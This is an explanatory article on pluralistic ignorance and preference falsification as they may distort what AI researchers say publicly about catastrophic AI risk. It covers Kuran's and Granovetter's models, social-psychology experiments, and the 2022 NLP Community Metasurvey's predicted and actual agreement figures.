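# Pluralistic ignorance and preference falsification about AI risk among researchers

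## What pluralistic ignorance and preference falsification are

Artificial intelligence researchers disagree about whether the systems they build could one day kill everyone or cause something nearly as bad. Legislators, journalists and other researchers treat the range of opinion in the field as evidence about the danger, and they learn about it from surveys, interviews, open letters and conversation. These sources can give a wrong picture because researchers may misjudge what their colleagues think, which social scientists call pluralistic ignorance, or publicly express views they don't hold, which is called preference falsification.

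Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many members of a group hold a view but wrongly believe that most of the others do not. Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for stating in public a view other than one's private one because of perceived social pressure. Unlike pluralistic ignorance, preference falsification does not require any false belief.

A first-order belief is what a person thinks about the matter itself, such as that an AI catastrophe has a one-in-ten chance of happening. A second-order belief is what a person thinks others think, such as that most colleagues would put the chance near zero. People discussing AI often call the first-order number P(doom), informal shorthand for a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. This stated probability can differ from what the person privately believes. A researcher can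 sound less worried in public than in private (understatement) or more worried (overstatement), and either is preference falsification if social pressure is the reason.

Kuran wrote mainly about what people want, and used the separate term "knowledge falsification" for misrepresenting what one knows. The two are hard to separate with AI risk, because a researcher who calls extinction far-fetched is reporting a belief and usually also taking a side on regulation. "Preference falsification" here therefore covers beliefs as well as wants. It doesn't cover silence, because a researcher who never raises the subject has stated nothing false, though colleagues may draw a false conclusion.

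Pluralistic ignorance is also a property of groups, not individuals. The social psychologist Dale Miller insists that the term applies only when a group's members share a mistaken view of one another. Miller (2023) adds in *A century of pluralistic ignorance* that the members are confident in this mistaken view.

### Either one without the other

In an imaginary department of a hundred researchers, sixty privately think an AI catastrophe is plausible. The researchers may or may not misread their colleagues' views, and may or may not hide their own, which gives four possible combinations.

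Suppose the sixty all tell their colleagues that the idea is silly, and everyone takes everyone else at their word. Each of the sixty then feels nearly alone. Preference falsification has produced pluralistic ignorance, which gives each person a reason to keep falsifying. This kind of silence can break easily. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be speaking openly before they will too. A few early speakers may set off a cascade, in which each person who speaks brings the next one over their threshold.

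Now suppose that nobody in the department says anything untrue. The sixty work on speech recognition or chip layout and never discuss AI risk at lunch, and the people who enjoy giving talks about it happen to be the ones who think it is nonsense. The sixty will still misjudge one another's views. Two studies found similar misjudgments, and their explanations don't require anyone to have lied. In 1972, Korte found that students at Vassar, a liberal American college, overestimated how liberal their peers were. He attributed this to a loud minority made up of the most liberal students and faculty. A 1982 study by Klofas and Toch found that prison guards thought their colleagues were harder on inmates than they really were, because the hardliners had made themselves the spokesmen.

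The department might instead run an anonymous poll and pin the result to the door. Everyone now knows the figure is sixty, but the sixty may still deny in public that they are worried. Miller's explanation is that learning that most people agree with you lowers your estimate of how many would rebuke you, but it need not lower your estimate of the chance that somebody will, or make the rebuke less unpleasant. One hostile grant reviewer can be enough to keep a researcher quiet. How the result is shared also matters. A result on the door is close to common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If the same result arrives in a hundred private emails, each researcher learns the number but not that the others know it too, and may go on acting as if they don't.

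Last, the sixty may say what they think, and everyone may know how common each view is. This is less unusual than the literature on pluralistic ignorance suggests. Miller notes that people in the aggregate are very good at estimating how common a belief or practice is among their peers. But accurate estimates don't show that people are being frank. In 2022, language-processing researchers predicted almost exactly how many of their peers thought an AI catastrophe plausible. That is evidence against misreading on that question, but it fits equally well whether researchers spoke openly or hid their worry and knew that others did too.

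So the two claims need different evidence. To show that people misread their group's views, an investigator needs their own answers to a survey question and their answers to a meta-question, which asks them to predict how the group will answer the first. To show that people hide their views, the investigator needs to compare what the same people say in private and in public. Testimony that a view carries a stigma can help show that people are under pressure to hide it, but not how many do.

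### Allport, Katz and the Princeton drinking studies

The American psychologist Floyd Allport described the phenomenon in *Social Psychology* (1924) as an "illusion of universality" of opinions. He thought it arose because people need to know what their peers feel and do, and have to infer it from limited and sometimes misleading information. He introduced the name "pluralistic ignorance" in a 1931 book written with his student Daniel Katz. Katz had surveyed college students and found that most white fraternity members claimed to have no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet consistently voted to keep them out. Those in favour of admission were a majority but believed they were a minority.

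Allport later saw opinion polling, then new, as a remedy for pluralistic ignorance. Allport's *Polls and the Science of Public Opinion* describes correcting it as one purpose of polls.

People who all behave alike may still think they differ because they explain their own behavior differently from everyone else's. Miller and McFarland tested this explanation in 1991, in experiments that Wardwell (1999) describes in *The Effects of the Outdoor Action Frosh Trip on Freshmen's Adaptation*. Participants read a nearly incomprehensible article alone, after the experimenter had told them they could come and find her if they had serious trouble with it. They guessed that 37% of the other participants would ask for help, but none did. In a second experiment, people read the article in groups of three to eight, and again nobody asked. Those who had been free to ask rated their own understanding lower,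 relative to the rest of the group, than those who had not had the option. They seem to have attributed their own silence to embarrassment and everyone else's to comprehension.

The best-known field research is Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller's four studies of drinking at Princeton, published in 1993. Alcohol was central to social life there, and the two psychologists suspected that many students went along with the drinking while privately disliking it. In the first study, they asked students how comfortable they felt with the drinking habits of Princeton students, and then how comfortable the average Princeton undergraduate felt. Students rated themselves as much less comfortable than the average student. They also overestimated how uniform their peers' comfort was, which is Allport's illusion again. The order of the questions might have produced the gap, or "the average student" might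 have been too vague to rate. The second study varied the order and asked about friends instead, and the gap remained.

The other two studies examined consequences. In the third study, male second-year students shifted their own attitudes over about eight weeks of an autumn term towards what they wrongly believed was the norm, while women did not. In the fourth, students thought the average student disliked a recent ban on beer kegs more than they did themselves. Those who felt out of step in this way were less willing to collect signatures or give time to a protest, and expected to attend fewer reunions.

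Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, later asked first-year students at the same university the same pair of questions, on a scale from 1 (not at all comfortable) to 11 (very comfortable). The 143 students who completed every stage of the study placed themselves at 6.98 on average and the average student at 7.76. Four to six months later the figures were 7.06 and 7.31. Some of the students had spent twenty minutes in a group discussion of pluralistic ignorance, and the rest had discussed responsible decisions about alcohol. The gap narrowed about equally in both groups, but students in the pluralistic ignorance group reported 3.10 drinks a week, compared with 5.05 in the other group. This difference in drinking only just reached statistical significance (p = .05). Schroeder and Prentice think the discussion weakened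 the pressure behind the drinking norm without changing what students took the norm to be.

The gap is real but modest, at less than one point on an eleven-point scale. It shows that students overrated their peers' comfort, but not that a majority mistook itself for a minority, as the strict definition requires. Perkins and Berkowitz came closer to showing such a mistake in 1986, when they had students choose among five statements about drinking. Schroeder and Prentice report that almost two thirds chose a moderate statement for themselves and fewer than 20% chose either of the two more permissive ones, but over 60% picked one of those two as the general campus attitude.

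All of these comparisons depend on who answers. Reed College's *What is Pluralistic Ignorance?*, a page from a social psychology course, describes the usual method, which is to average the members' own attitudes, average their guesses about the group, and test whether the two averages differ significantly. It warns that the sample has to represent the group. If worried researchers are more likely than others to fill in a questionnaire about AI risk, the measured level of worry will be too high, and accurate guesses about the whole field will look like underestimates.

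There is also no good way to predict where pluralistic ignorance will appear. Miller concedes that researchers have mostly found it by accident and very seldom predicted it. Other groups have misjudged their own members' views on drinking or segregation, which is a reason to check whether AI researchers do the same, but little reason to assume they do.

### The false consensus effect

The false consensus effect is the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's own view. It leads a worried researcher to overestimate how many colleagues are worried, whereas pluralistic ignorance leads the same researcher to underestimate the number.

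A group can show both false consensus and pluralistic ignorance at once, because they are measured differently. False consensus is a correlation between people's own views and their guesses about the group, while pluralistic ignorance is a difference between the group's true average and its average guess. Suppose that in the department of a hundred, the sixty worried researchers guess on average that 40% of their colleagues are worried, and the other forty guess 20%. There is false consensus because the worried researchers guess higher than the unworried ones. There is also pluralistic ignorance because the average guess across the department is 32%, while the true figure is 60%.

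Miller says that false consensus errors cancel out across a group, which is exactly true only when the two camps are the same size or their errors happen to balance. If the sixty guess 70% and the forty guess 50%, the camps are each ten points off in opposite directions, and the average guess is 62%, slightly too high. The discrepancy is small here, but it grows as the majority grows. A survey that reports only how the guesses of the worried and the unworried differ therefore doesn't show whether the field as a whole misjudges itself.

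### Who counts as a researcher

"AI researchers" covers at least three groups, with different reasons to watch what they say. Authors at machine learning conferences, many of them academics, depend on peer reviewers, hiring committees and grant panels, so a reputation for alarmism or naivety could hurt their careers. Employees of AI companies depend on the firm for their salaries and often own shares in it, and what they say in public reflects on it. People who work on AI safety, meaning research into how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, get money and status from institutions that take the danger seriously, so they may find it awkward to give low estimates of the risk.

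One person can belong to all three groups, so "peers" in a meta-question can refer to different sets of people. A safety researcher at a company may know exactly what close colleagues think but be badly wrong about what authors at a large conference think. Pluralistic ignorance can also take opposite forms in different places, with worried people feeling alone in a university department and unworried people feeling alone at a safety organisation.

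### Forecasts that nobody can score

In most fields that forecast, people who report numbers they don't believe eventually look bad when the results come in. Forecasts of human extinction lack this check because nobody would be left to credit those who predicted it. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not; lower is better. If humanity survives the period in question, a forecast of 30% scores 0.09, a forecast of 5% scores 0.0025, and a forecast of 0% scores a perfect 0. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody calculates the scores. The forecaster who said 0% therefore comes first whenever there is a ranking, whether or not that forecast was sensible. Survival doesn't refute the other forecasts, since someone who said 5% also thought survival very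 likely. Forecasters can earn some trust by predicting when a system will pass a particular test, which anyone can check, but skill at those predictions may not carry over to predicting catastrophe. With so little to gain from being accurate, researchers have more room to let the likely reactions of colleagues, employers and funders influence the figure they give.

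## How private views and public statements come apart

How much those reactions change what people say depends on what else they care about. Kuran described this trade-off in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) and several earlier papers.

### What a speaker weighs

A speaker in Kuran's model cares about the outcome, reputation and telling the truth. The outcome has intrinsic value, since a researcher who wants strict AI regulation is better off if it passes. Reputation covers how the audience responds to a statement, from invitations to ridicule. People also like to say what they think. In an early paper quoted in the Substack post *Quick Take*, Kuran argues that if expressing a preference brings satisfaction, concealing it must have a downside.

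The outcome matters most when the speaker can decide it, as when a minister asks one trusted adviser whether to approve a project. Truthfulness matters most when nobody can trace the answer, or when the speaker holds the view so strongly that denying it would be hard to live with. Reputation matters most when the speaker is named, is one of thousands speaking, and has an audience that can reward or punish them.

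In *Sparks and prairie fires*, a paper about revolutions that nobody foresaw, Kuran (1989) assumes that citizens don't consider the political outcome when they decide what to say publicly. He allows that a lieutenant stationed in the capital matters more than a peasant in a remote region. But there are many lieutenants, and even an influential citizen has very little effect on who governs. Citizens know this, so they take the political order as given and weigh their own gains and losses. Because their public statements hardly affect the outcome, they lose almost nothing by misstating their views except the satisfaction of being honest.

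Kuran's shortcut is less reliable for human extinction than for most subjects. To use invented numbers, suppose a researcher puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10%, and thinks that speaking frankly has a one in ten million chance of preventing it if it would otherwise happen. Speaking frankly then improves the researcher's own chance of survival by one in a hundred million, which nobody would risk a job for. But a researcher who cares equally about all eight billion people alive would count it as saving 80 lives on average. The shortcut therefore works for people who think mainly of themselves or don't do the calculation, but may fail for people who do it and take the result seriously.

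Kuran's 1989 model places every position on a scale from 0 to 1. Here, 0 can stand for no worry about AI and 1 for extreme worry. A camp at each end rewards its own supporters, and the reward grows with the camp's share of the group. Someone who publicly takes a middle position gets no reward from either camp, which Kuran admits is an extreme simplification. People lose more by lying the further their statement is from what they think.

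Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that the reputational reward is r times the camp's share and the satisfaction of honesty is n times the closeness of statement to belief. Let S be the share of the group that people expect to side with the worried camp. A person whose private position is x then does better in the worried camp if

x > 1/2 + (r/2n)(1 − 2S).

If r is half of n and nobody expects anyone to side with the worried, S is 0 and the cut-off is 0.75, so a person at 0.6, who leans towards worry, understates it by siding with the unworried. If people instead expect 90% to side with the worried, the cut-off falls to 0.3, and a person at 0.4, who leans the other way, overstates their worry by siding with the worried. Only people's expectations of others have changed between the two cases. If r is larger than n, the cut-off at S = 0 is above 1, and even the most worried person in the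 group sides with the unworried.

Unlike Kuran's theory, an earlier one by the economist Gordon Tullock has no honesty term, so it implies that everybody changes sides as soon as switching becomes better for their reputations. Kuran points out that the Shah of Iran's supporters did not all desert him at once in 1978 and 1979, and that some held out at great risk even after he had fallen. On Kuran's account, these were the people who privately preferred the Shah most strongly, because switching would have required them to tell the biggest lie.

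### What an honest listener hears

A listener who takes every statement at face value can go badly wrong even if nobody lies. Let c be the share of a group that is worried. Suppose each worried member speaks up with probability a, and each of the others with probability b. The worried speakers then make up a fraction ca of the group, and the other speakers a fraction (1 − c)b, so the worried share of the voices is

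ca / (ca + (1 − c)b).

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 40% are worried about AI risk. Worry is awkward to admit, so only 5% of the worried researchers speak publicly, compared with 20% of the rest. That makes 20 worried speakers and 120 others, so someone judging by public statements would think about 14% of the field is worried.

In another group of a thousand, 30% hold an alarming view and are keen to spread it. Half of them speak up, compared with 10% of the others. A listener hears 150 alarmed voices and 70 calm ones, so 68% of the group appear to hold a view that only 30% hold.

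The formula is simpler when written as odds. The odds that a speaker is worried equal the true odds, c to 1 − c, multiplied by a/b. In the first group the true odds are 2 to 3, and the worried are a quarter as likely to speak as the unworried, which gives 1 to 6. Only the ratio of a to b matters, so if everyone became twice as likely to speak, the listener would be just as wrong. Listening to more people doesn't help either, because they are selected in the same way.

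The ratio can also change with the audience. Suppose 35% of a field is worried, and at conferences the worried are a quarter as likely to speak as the others. Someone who goes to conferences would then conclude that 12% of the field is worried. If journalists' preference for dramatic statements makes the worried five times as likely to appear in newspapers, a reader would conclude that 73% is worried. Journalists do much of the selecting in the second case, so a and b have to include their choices as well as the researchers' willingness to speak.

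Some people who speak may also lie about their views. If half of the 20 worried speakers in the first group deny being worried, the listener hears 10 worried voices out of 140, or 7%. But in this example, silence had already lowered the figure from 40% to 14%.

### Thresholds and sudden shifts

So far a and b have been fixed numbers, but people often decide whether to speak by looking at who else is speaking. Granovetter (1978) built a theory of group behaviour on this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. Its abstract puts a person's threshold at the point where the net benefits of joining in begin to exceed the net costs.

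A small version of his best-known example has ten people with thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 speaks first. The person with threshold 1 then speaks, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have spoken. If the threshold of 1 is changed to 2, the first person still speaks, but everyone else needs at least two others to have spoken and sees only one. Only one person speaks instead of ten, although the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

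An observer who saw only who spoke would conclude that the first group agreed with the view and the second rejected it, even though all twenty people might hold it. A group's average willingness to speak doesn't reliably predict whether its members will. Ten people who each have a threshold of 1 are, on average, much readier to speak than the first group, but none of them ever will. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit Granovetter with moving attention from the average level of interest in a group to how that interest is distributed.

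In Kuran's model, thresholds come from the trade-off between reputation and honesty. In one of his worked cases, public support for the opposition is zero and stays there unless expectations change. If people come to expect that more than a fifth of the population, weighted by influence, will back the opposition, support climbs until everyone has joined, but if they expect less than a fifth, it falls back to zero. Private opinion is the same in both cases. Kuran suggests that news of how many people are hiding their views could be enough to raise expectations above that level.

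Private opinion can also shift without changing public opinion. In Kuran's model, such a shift can make a revolution possible but cannot start one. In a later case, a fifth of the population wants the most complete change on offer, but public support is still zero because nobody gains by being the first to support it publicly.

Kuran's historical evidence mostly shows how surprised people were. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study called the country an island of stability. The following spring the Ayatollah Khomeini, who was directing the opposition from exile, told close associates that the Shah would manage to put the fire out. These facts fit a population that was hiding its views, but they fit equally well with one that changed its mind quickly.

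Duffy and Lafky (2018), in *Living a Lie*, studied preference falsification in the laboratory, where they could control what participants privately preferred. Participants played a game in which expressing their preferences honestly could conflict with their wish to match everyone else. The results supported the main prediction that people may keep falsifying their preferences even after a previously unpopular opinion becomes the majority one, because members of the new majority don't know about one another.

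Preference falsification continues after a cascade. The crowds that brought down the Shah included people who had done well under his rule and stood to lose from a religious government. Kuran thinks that new regimes persecute their own supporters partly because they suspect, correctly, that some joined only when it became safe or profitable. Those who joined late have reason to claim they converted earlier. After elections, too, more people claim to have voted for the winner than did. Once worry about AI has become respectable, a researcher who says they had been worried for years may be telling the truth, but the claim is weak evidence of what they thought at the time.

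### Deferring to a consensus that isn't there

A group can also understate its worry even when every member is sincere. Suppose researchers' independent estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe average 10%, but they believe their colleagues' average is 3%. A researcher whose own estimate is 10% may reason that colleagues have seen evidence too, weight the two figures equally, and report 6.5%.

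They would also write this number on an anonymous form, so they are not falsifying their preferences, and a study that compared private answers with public ones would find no gap. But their mistaken belief about their colleagues has lowered the number by about a third.

Deferring to colleagues is often sensible. If colleagues had assessed the evidence separately and arrived at 3%, a researcher at 10% would have good reason to lower their estimate. The researcher's only mistake is about what the colleagues think, and whether it gets corrected depends on what people remember. Suppose someone publishes the true average of the reports, 6.5%. Researchers who remember that their own judgement was 10% will average the two and report 8.25%, then 9.1% the next time, and so on back towards 10%. But researchers who have come to think of 6.5% as their own view will see that everybody agrees with them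 and keep reporting 6.5%.

Social psychologists call this informational influence, following others in order to be right, and distinguish it from normative influence, following others to gain their approval. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, use the distinction to separate herd behaviour, in which people copy others they wrongly think are better informed, from pluralistic ignorance, in which people hide their dissent from a majority they wrongly think exists. This definition of pluralistic ignorance is narrower than the usual one. Good information about colleagues' views should correct a researcher who was deferring to them, but Miller's point about rebukes still applies to one who is hiding dissent.

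### Enforcing a norm one privately rejects

Silence and deference explain why people go along with a view they don't hold, but it is harder to explain why they would press it on others. One reason may be that attacking dissenters makes them look like believers, when merely going along could make them look like hypocrites.

Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, worked out the consequences in a computer simulation of 1,000 people arranged on a grid, each with eight neighbours. In the basic set-up, five people held a fixed belief in a norm, and the other 995 opposed it with fairly weak convictions of varying strength. An opponent complied with the norm when the share of neighbours pressing for it, minus the share pressing against it, exceeded the strength of the opponent's conviction. If the difference exceeded that strength by 0.125, the equivalent of one more neighbour,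 the opponent also started pressing others to comply.

The norm did not spread when the five believers were scattered at random, but it usually spread to the whole population when they were placed together. An opponent next to three believers feels a pressure of three-eighths, or 0.375. Subtracting the 0.125 leaves 0.25, and about two-thirds of the opponents had convictions weaker than that. These opponents began enforcing the norm, and their own neighbours then faced three enforcers. Once everyone nearby complied, the believers could stop enforcing, and the opponents kept the norm going by themselves.

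The cascade depended on people seeing only their neighbours. When everyone could see everyone, believers had to make up about a third of the population before they could force the rest to comply. Replacing more than a tenth of the ties between neighbours with random ties to distant people also prevented cascades. Centola and colleagues describe this as a sampling problem, in which people comply because the few others they can see are unrepresentative. In another run, they let opponents gradually come to believe in the norm they were enforcing. The norm then collapsed, because the converts no longer had anything to prove and stopped pressing others to comply.

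All this follows from rules that the three sociologists chose, and they don't claim that it describes any real group. They also mention contrary evidence from the sociologist James Kitts, who studied five vegetarian housing cooperatives. He found that close local ties gave members a more accurate picture of the group, because they admitted to their friends that they broke the cooperative's rules. Members of a tight-knit research group might therefore hide their doubts from one another, or the group might be the only place where they discuss them.

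Willer and colleagues tested the psychology behind the simulation. In their first experiment, 52 students tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine. All three came from the same bottle, but the experimenters had added vinegar to one. Each student first saw ratings from four supposed fellow tasters, who were simulated by a computer. These tasters praised one of the two untouched cups and gave the other very low marks. After the student had rated the wines, a fifth simulated taster disagreed with the others and gave the two untouched cups the same mark. Then the students graded one another's ability as tasters, half of them in secret and half in front of the group.

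Of the 51 students whose data survived, 27 matched the consensus by rating the second cup below the first. Eleven rated it higher, so some of the 27 had probably imagined a difference rather than conformed. The grading is stronger evidence. Students who had gone along with the consensus graded the dissenter below the other tasters when the group could see their grades, but above them when the grades were secret. The other students preferred the dissenter in both conditions.

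A second experiment, with 76 students, replaced the wine with a passage of academic prose that the physicist Alan Sokal had written as deliberate nonsense. The experimenters attributed it to an invented Harvard professor. Students who rated the passage in secret gave it an average of 1.56, on a scale where an A counts as 4 and a D as 1. Those who rated it publicly, after four favourable reviews, gave it an average of 2.73. Students who had praised the passage marked down a critic of it when they graded in public, but graded the critic about the same as everyone else when they graded in secret.

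Attacking a dissenter also seems to make a person's public opinion look more sincere. In the third experiment, 45 students read about someone who had praised the Sokal passage in front of a group, and guessed how that person had rated it in a confidential questionnaire. On average, they guessed 7.73 out of 10 if the person had also given a critic of the passage a low mark for competence, and 6.31 if not.

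The samples are small, and the participants were students who dealt with strangers through a computer and risked nothing. The experimenters inferred people's private beliefs from secret grades and other students' anonymous ratings rather than asking directly. A pilot version failed because participants did not go along with the four simulated tasters who praised the wine with vinegar in it. Willer and colleagues suggest that people may need to be somewhat unsure of their own view before mild pressure can sway them. Most researchers are somewhat uncertain about the chance of an AI catastrophe, so they easily meet that condition.

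The signal may also be less reliable than the third experiment implies. *Faking It Is Hard to Do* (Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, 2019) cites accounts of real groups in which audiences were often quick to suspect that an enforcer had something to hide. In a field where enforcers often did have something to hide, a researcher who mocked a colleague's fears of AI might share them. Testimony about stigma would then show that the mockery happened, but not what the mockers believed.

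### Whether the theory could turn out to be wrong

The main objection to theories of hidden opinion is that they can explain any outcome after the fact. If researchers in a field say little about catastrophe, a proponent can claim that they are hiding their worry. If many suddenly speak up, the proponent can claim that the hidden worry has come out, and if nobody speaks up for fifty years, that nothing has yet set off the cascade.

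The selective-speech formula has the same weakness. Suppose that 14% of the researchers who speak publicly about AI risk are worried about it. If worried researchers are a quarter as likely to speak as the others, about 40% of the field is worried. If the two groups are equally likely to speak, the share is 14%, and if worried researchers are five times as likely to speak, it is about 3%. Someone who picks this ratio without measuring it can get whatever answer they want, so the same public statements can be cited to argue that the field is more worried than it appears or less.

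Kuran makes a similar complaint about other theories. After a revolution, he writes, "almost any writer with a modicum of imagination" can explain it with nearly any social theory, because so many grievances have come into the open. Historians then notice the facts that point towards the revolution and forget the rest. Writers who trace the Iranian revolution to economic disappointment, for example, have to explain why Turkey, Brazil and India had severe economic shocks in the same decade but no revolution. Kuran thinks his own theory does better because it explains why the same event looks unlikely beforehand and inevitable afterwards.

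He accepted that there was some truth in the charge that nobody can observe hidden preferences, but replied that researchers collect data when a theory gives them a reason to. He pointed to the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation that was developing ways to measure private opinion and the forces that make it differ from public opinion. He hoped it might soon be possible to track how close a society was to a revolution. He also warned that publishing such a finding could set off the revolution or lead the government to prevent it.

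That paper appeared in 1989, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell the same year, again to general surprise. The title of Kuran's *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995) suggests less hope of predicting revolutions. The French sociologist François Chazel calls Kuran's theory ingenious, but also gives some credit to the view that revolutions are unpredictable because whether people will mobilise is so uncertain.

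So the theory is of little use for predicting when opinion will shift, and a surprising shift does little to confirm it, since surprises have other causes. It is easier to test by comparing what people say in different settings. If Kuran is right, people should answer differently when others can identify them, and those with the strongest private views should be the first to speak against the prevailing opinion. Investigators can also protect respondents by using a list experiment. One group sees four harmless statements, another sees the same four plus a sensitive one, and everybody reports only how many they agree with. If the averages are 1.2 and 1.5, about 30% of the second group agreed with the sensitive statement, and nobody had to say so individually.

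If researchers say the same thing in private as in public, someone who believes they are falsifying their views can still argue that they didn't trust the promise of anonymity. An investigator can prevent this objection by stating before the study which setting will count as private. If the private and public answers then match, the researchers are not falsifying their views in that study. They may still be deferring to a consensus that doesn't exist, and detecting that requires a meta-question, which asks them what they think their colleagues believe.

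## Surveys that asked researchers to predict their peers' views

The best evidence on what AI researchers think their colleagues believe comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey in May and June 2022 and reported the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2023). They modelled it on surveys in which philosophers had asked members of their own profession what they believed and what they thought their peers believed.

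### The NLP Community Metasurvey

Respondents read 32 statements about contested matters in the field and marked each one "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". There was no neutral option, but respondents could instead say that the question was ill-posed, that they didn't know enough, or that they preferred not to answer. The percentages exclude these responses.

After each group of statements, respondents answered meta-questions in which they predicted what percentage of their peers would agree or weakly agree with each statement. They chose one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%. To average the predictions, Michael and colleagues counted each range as its midpoint, such as 30% for 20–40%.

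"Peers" meant people with at least two publications in the main computational linguistics venues in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 belonged to this group, about 5% of its 6,323 members. The published results cover only these 327.

The table gives eight of the statements in shortened form. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do, though survey respondents used their own definitions. The numbers come from the paper's charts, which differ slightly from its text in places.

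| Statement | Average prediction | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
| Recent work is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Understanding AGI, its benefits and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 35% | 41% |
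| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |
| NLP researchers should make more use of insights from other sciences | 53% | 82% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |

On average, respondents predicted that 37% of their peers would agree that catastrophe was plausible, close to the actual 36%. Worried respondents could not have been in a state of pluralistic ignorance about this statement, because nearly two-thirds of those who took a side disagreed with it, and anyone who agreed was therefore right to think that most colleagues did not.

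Such accuracy was unusual in this survey. Across the 32 statements, the average prediction was off by about 12 percentage points, and it was within two points of the actual figure for only seven. Respondents thought belief in scaling was almost three times as common as it was. They also badly underestimated support for interdisciplinary work, and only 11% chose the correct range, 80–100%.

The clearest signs of pluralistic ignorance are on questions that have little to do with AI risk. Two-thirds of respondents thought most published NLP research was of dubious scientific value, but on average they guessed that just under half would say so. Sixty-one percent thought that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would draw on linguistics or cognitive science, while the average guess was 42%. Michael and colleagues suggest that people who doubt the quality of the field's research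 may be less likely to say so in public, or that colleagues may see the vocal critics as unrepresentative.

They describe AGI, by contrast, as a known controversy. The field is divided over it, and the average prediction reflects the division. They also point out that anyone who reads the results now knows that researchers are aware of the division, which brings the disagreement a little closer to common knowledge.

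### Accurate on average, wrong one by one

An average of 37% can come from very different sets of guesses. If 65% of respondents choose 20–40% and the rest choose 40–60%, the average is 37% and nobody is far off. If half choose 0–20%, 15% choose 40–60% and 35% choose 60–80%, the average is still 37%, but nobody has chosen 20–40%, the range that contains the true figure.

The guesses about support for regulation roughly fit the second pattern. The average guess was only six points too low, but 31% of respondents chose 0–20%, less than half the actual level of support. The other respondents must have guessed about 46% on average, which is slightly too high, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

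An accurate average prediction can also hide opposite errors by different groups. Suppose the 36% who thought an AI catastrophe plausible guessed on average that 20% of their peers agreed, and everyone else guessed 47%. The overall average would be 37%, but the worried respondents would have greatly underestimated how many peers shared their view. If the worried had guessed 50% and the others 30%, the average would again be 37%, but each group would have overestimated how common its own view was, which is a false consensus effect. Worried researchers might keep quiet in the first case because they think they have few allies, and might speak up too confidently in the second. To distinguish the two cases, an investigator has to compare the predictions of those who agreed with the predictions of those who didn't.

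None of this would be pluralistic ignorance as Miller uses the term, because he requires a shared mistake. But it would affect who speaks, since each person acts on their own guess about colleagues' views, not the average guess.

### Guesses that drift towards 50%

People who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess near the middle. Michael and colleagues suggest this may be why respondents thought so many issues were more evenly contested than they were. This complicates the result on catastrophe, because guessing near the middle should have produced a wrong answer there too.

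Suppose that guesses follow the rule

predicted = 50 + 0.4 × (actual − 50).

The average guess would then be 66% for a view that 90% of the field holds and 34% for a view that 10% holds. For a true figure of 36%, the rule predicts 44%, but respondents guessed 37%.

The difference may have arisen because respondents knew more about their colleagues' views on catastrophe than on most other subjects, and so had less reason to guess near 50%. But two errors may also have cancelled out, if respondents underestimated how worried their colleagues were and then moved their guesses towards 50% because they were unsure. Under the rule, a guess of 37% corresponds to a true figure of 17.5%. On this reading, respondents' underlying impression was that fewer than one in five colleagues thought a catastrophe plausible, when more than one in three did.

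That would be a striking underestimate, but it depends on the assumed slope of 0.4 and on the assumption that guesses drift towards exactly 50%. A straight line fitted to the survey's own 32 pairs of predicted and actual figures has a similar slope, 0.44, but it gives a guess of about 41% for a true figure of 36%, because respondents generally guessed low. The guess on catastrophe was only four points below that line, less than the typical distance of about seven.

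Guesses about other statements with almost the same level of support show how much luck is involved. Respondents guessed that 47% would agree that text-only tests can measure language understanding, but 36% did. They guessed that 38% would say most recent research on model architectures was on the wrong track, and 37% did. So the one-point error on catastrophe isn't evidence of unusual insight, and the four-point distance from the line isn't good evidence of a hidden underestimate.

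The result is evidence against the idea that respondents judged the field only by who spoke publicly, with worried researchers a quarter as likely to speak as the others. Under those assumptions, the selective-speech formula gives a guess of about 12%, but respondents guessed three times that. Either public speech in NLP was less lopsided than assumed, or respondents had other ways of finding out what colleagues thought, such as talking to them.

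### What "plausible" meant

A person's answer to the catastrophe statement is weak evidence of how worried they are. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have taken "plausible" to mean possible, and others to mean likely. Someone with a P(doom) of 1% and someone with a P(doom) of 50% could both have agreed. The 36% who agreed also include everyone who chose "weakly agree", which the survey told respondents to select if they leaned only slightly that way.

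Respondents also imagined different events. Some called the idea that AI might start a nuclear war ridiculous, since nobody would give it control of the weapons. Others thought that a mistake by an AI system with a minor role in a warning system could be disastrous if countries were already close to war. Some objected that "all-out nuclear war" was too extreme, and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Others objected to describing AI systems as making decisions, because people choose the data, the design and the use.

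Part of the vagueness came from how the team wrote the questions. In a forum post, *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a team member explains that people who tried out early versions pushed for wordings that seemed controversial. A reader commented on the post that they had expected fewer NLP researchers to take AGI seriously or to see it as potentially catastrophic. One reader's surprise is weak evidence, but researchers in the field could have known their peers' views well while people outside it did not.

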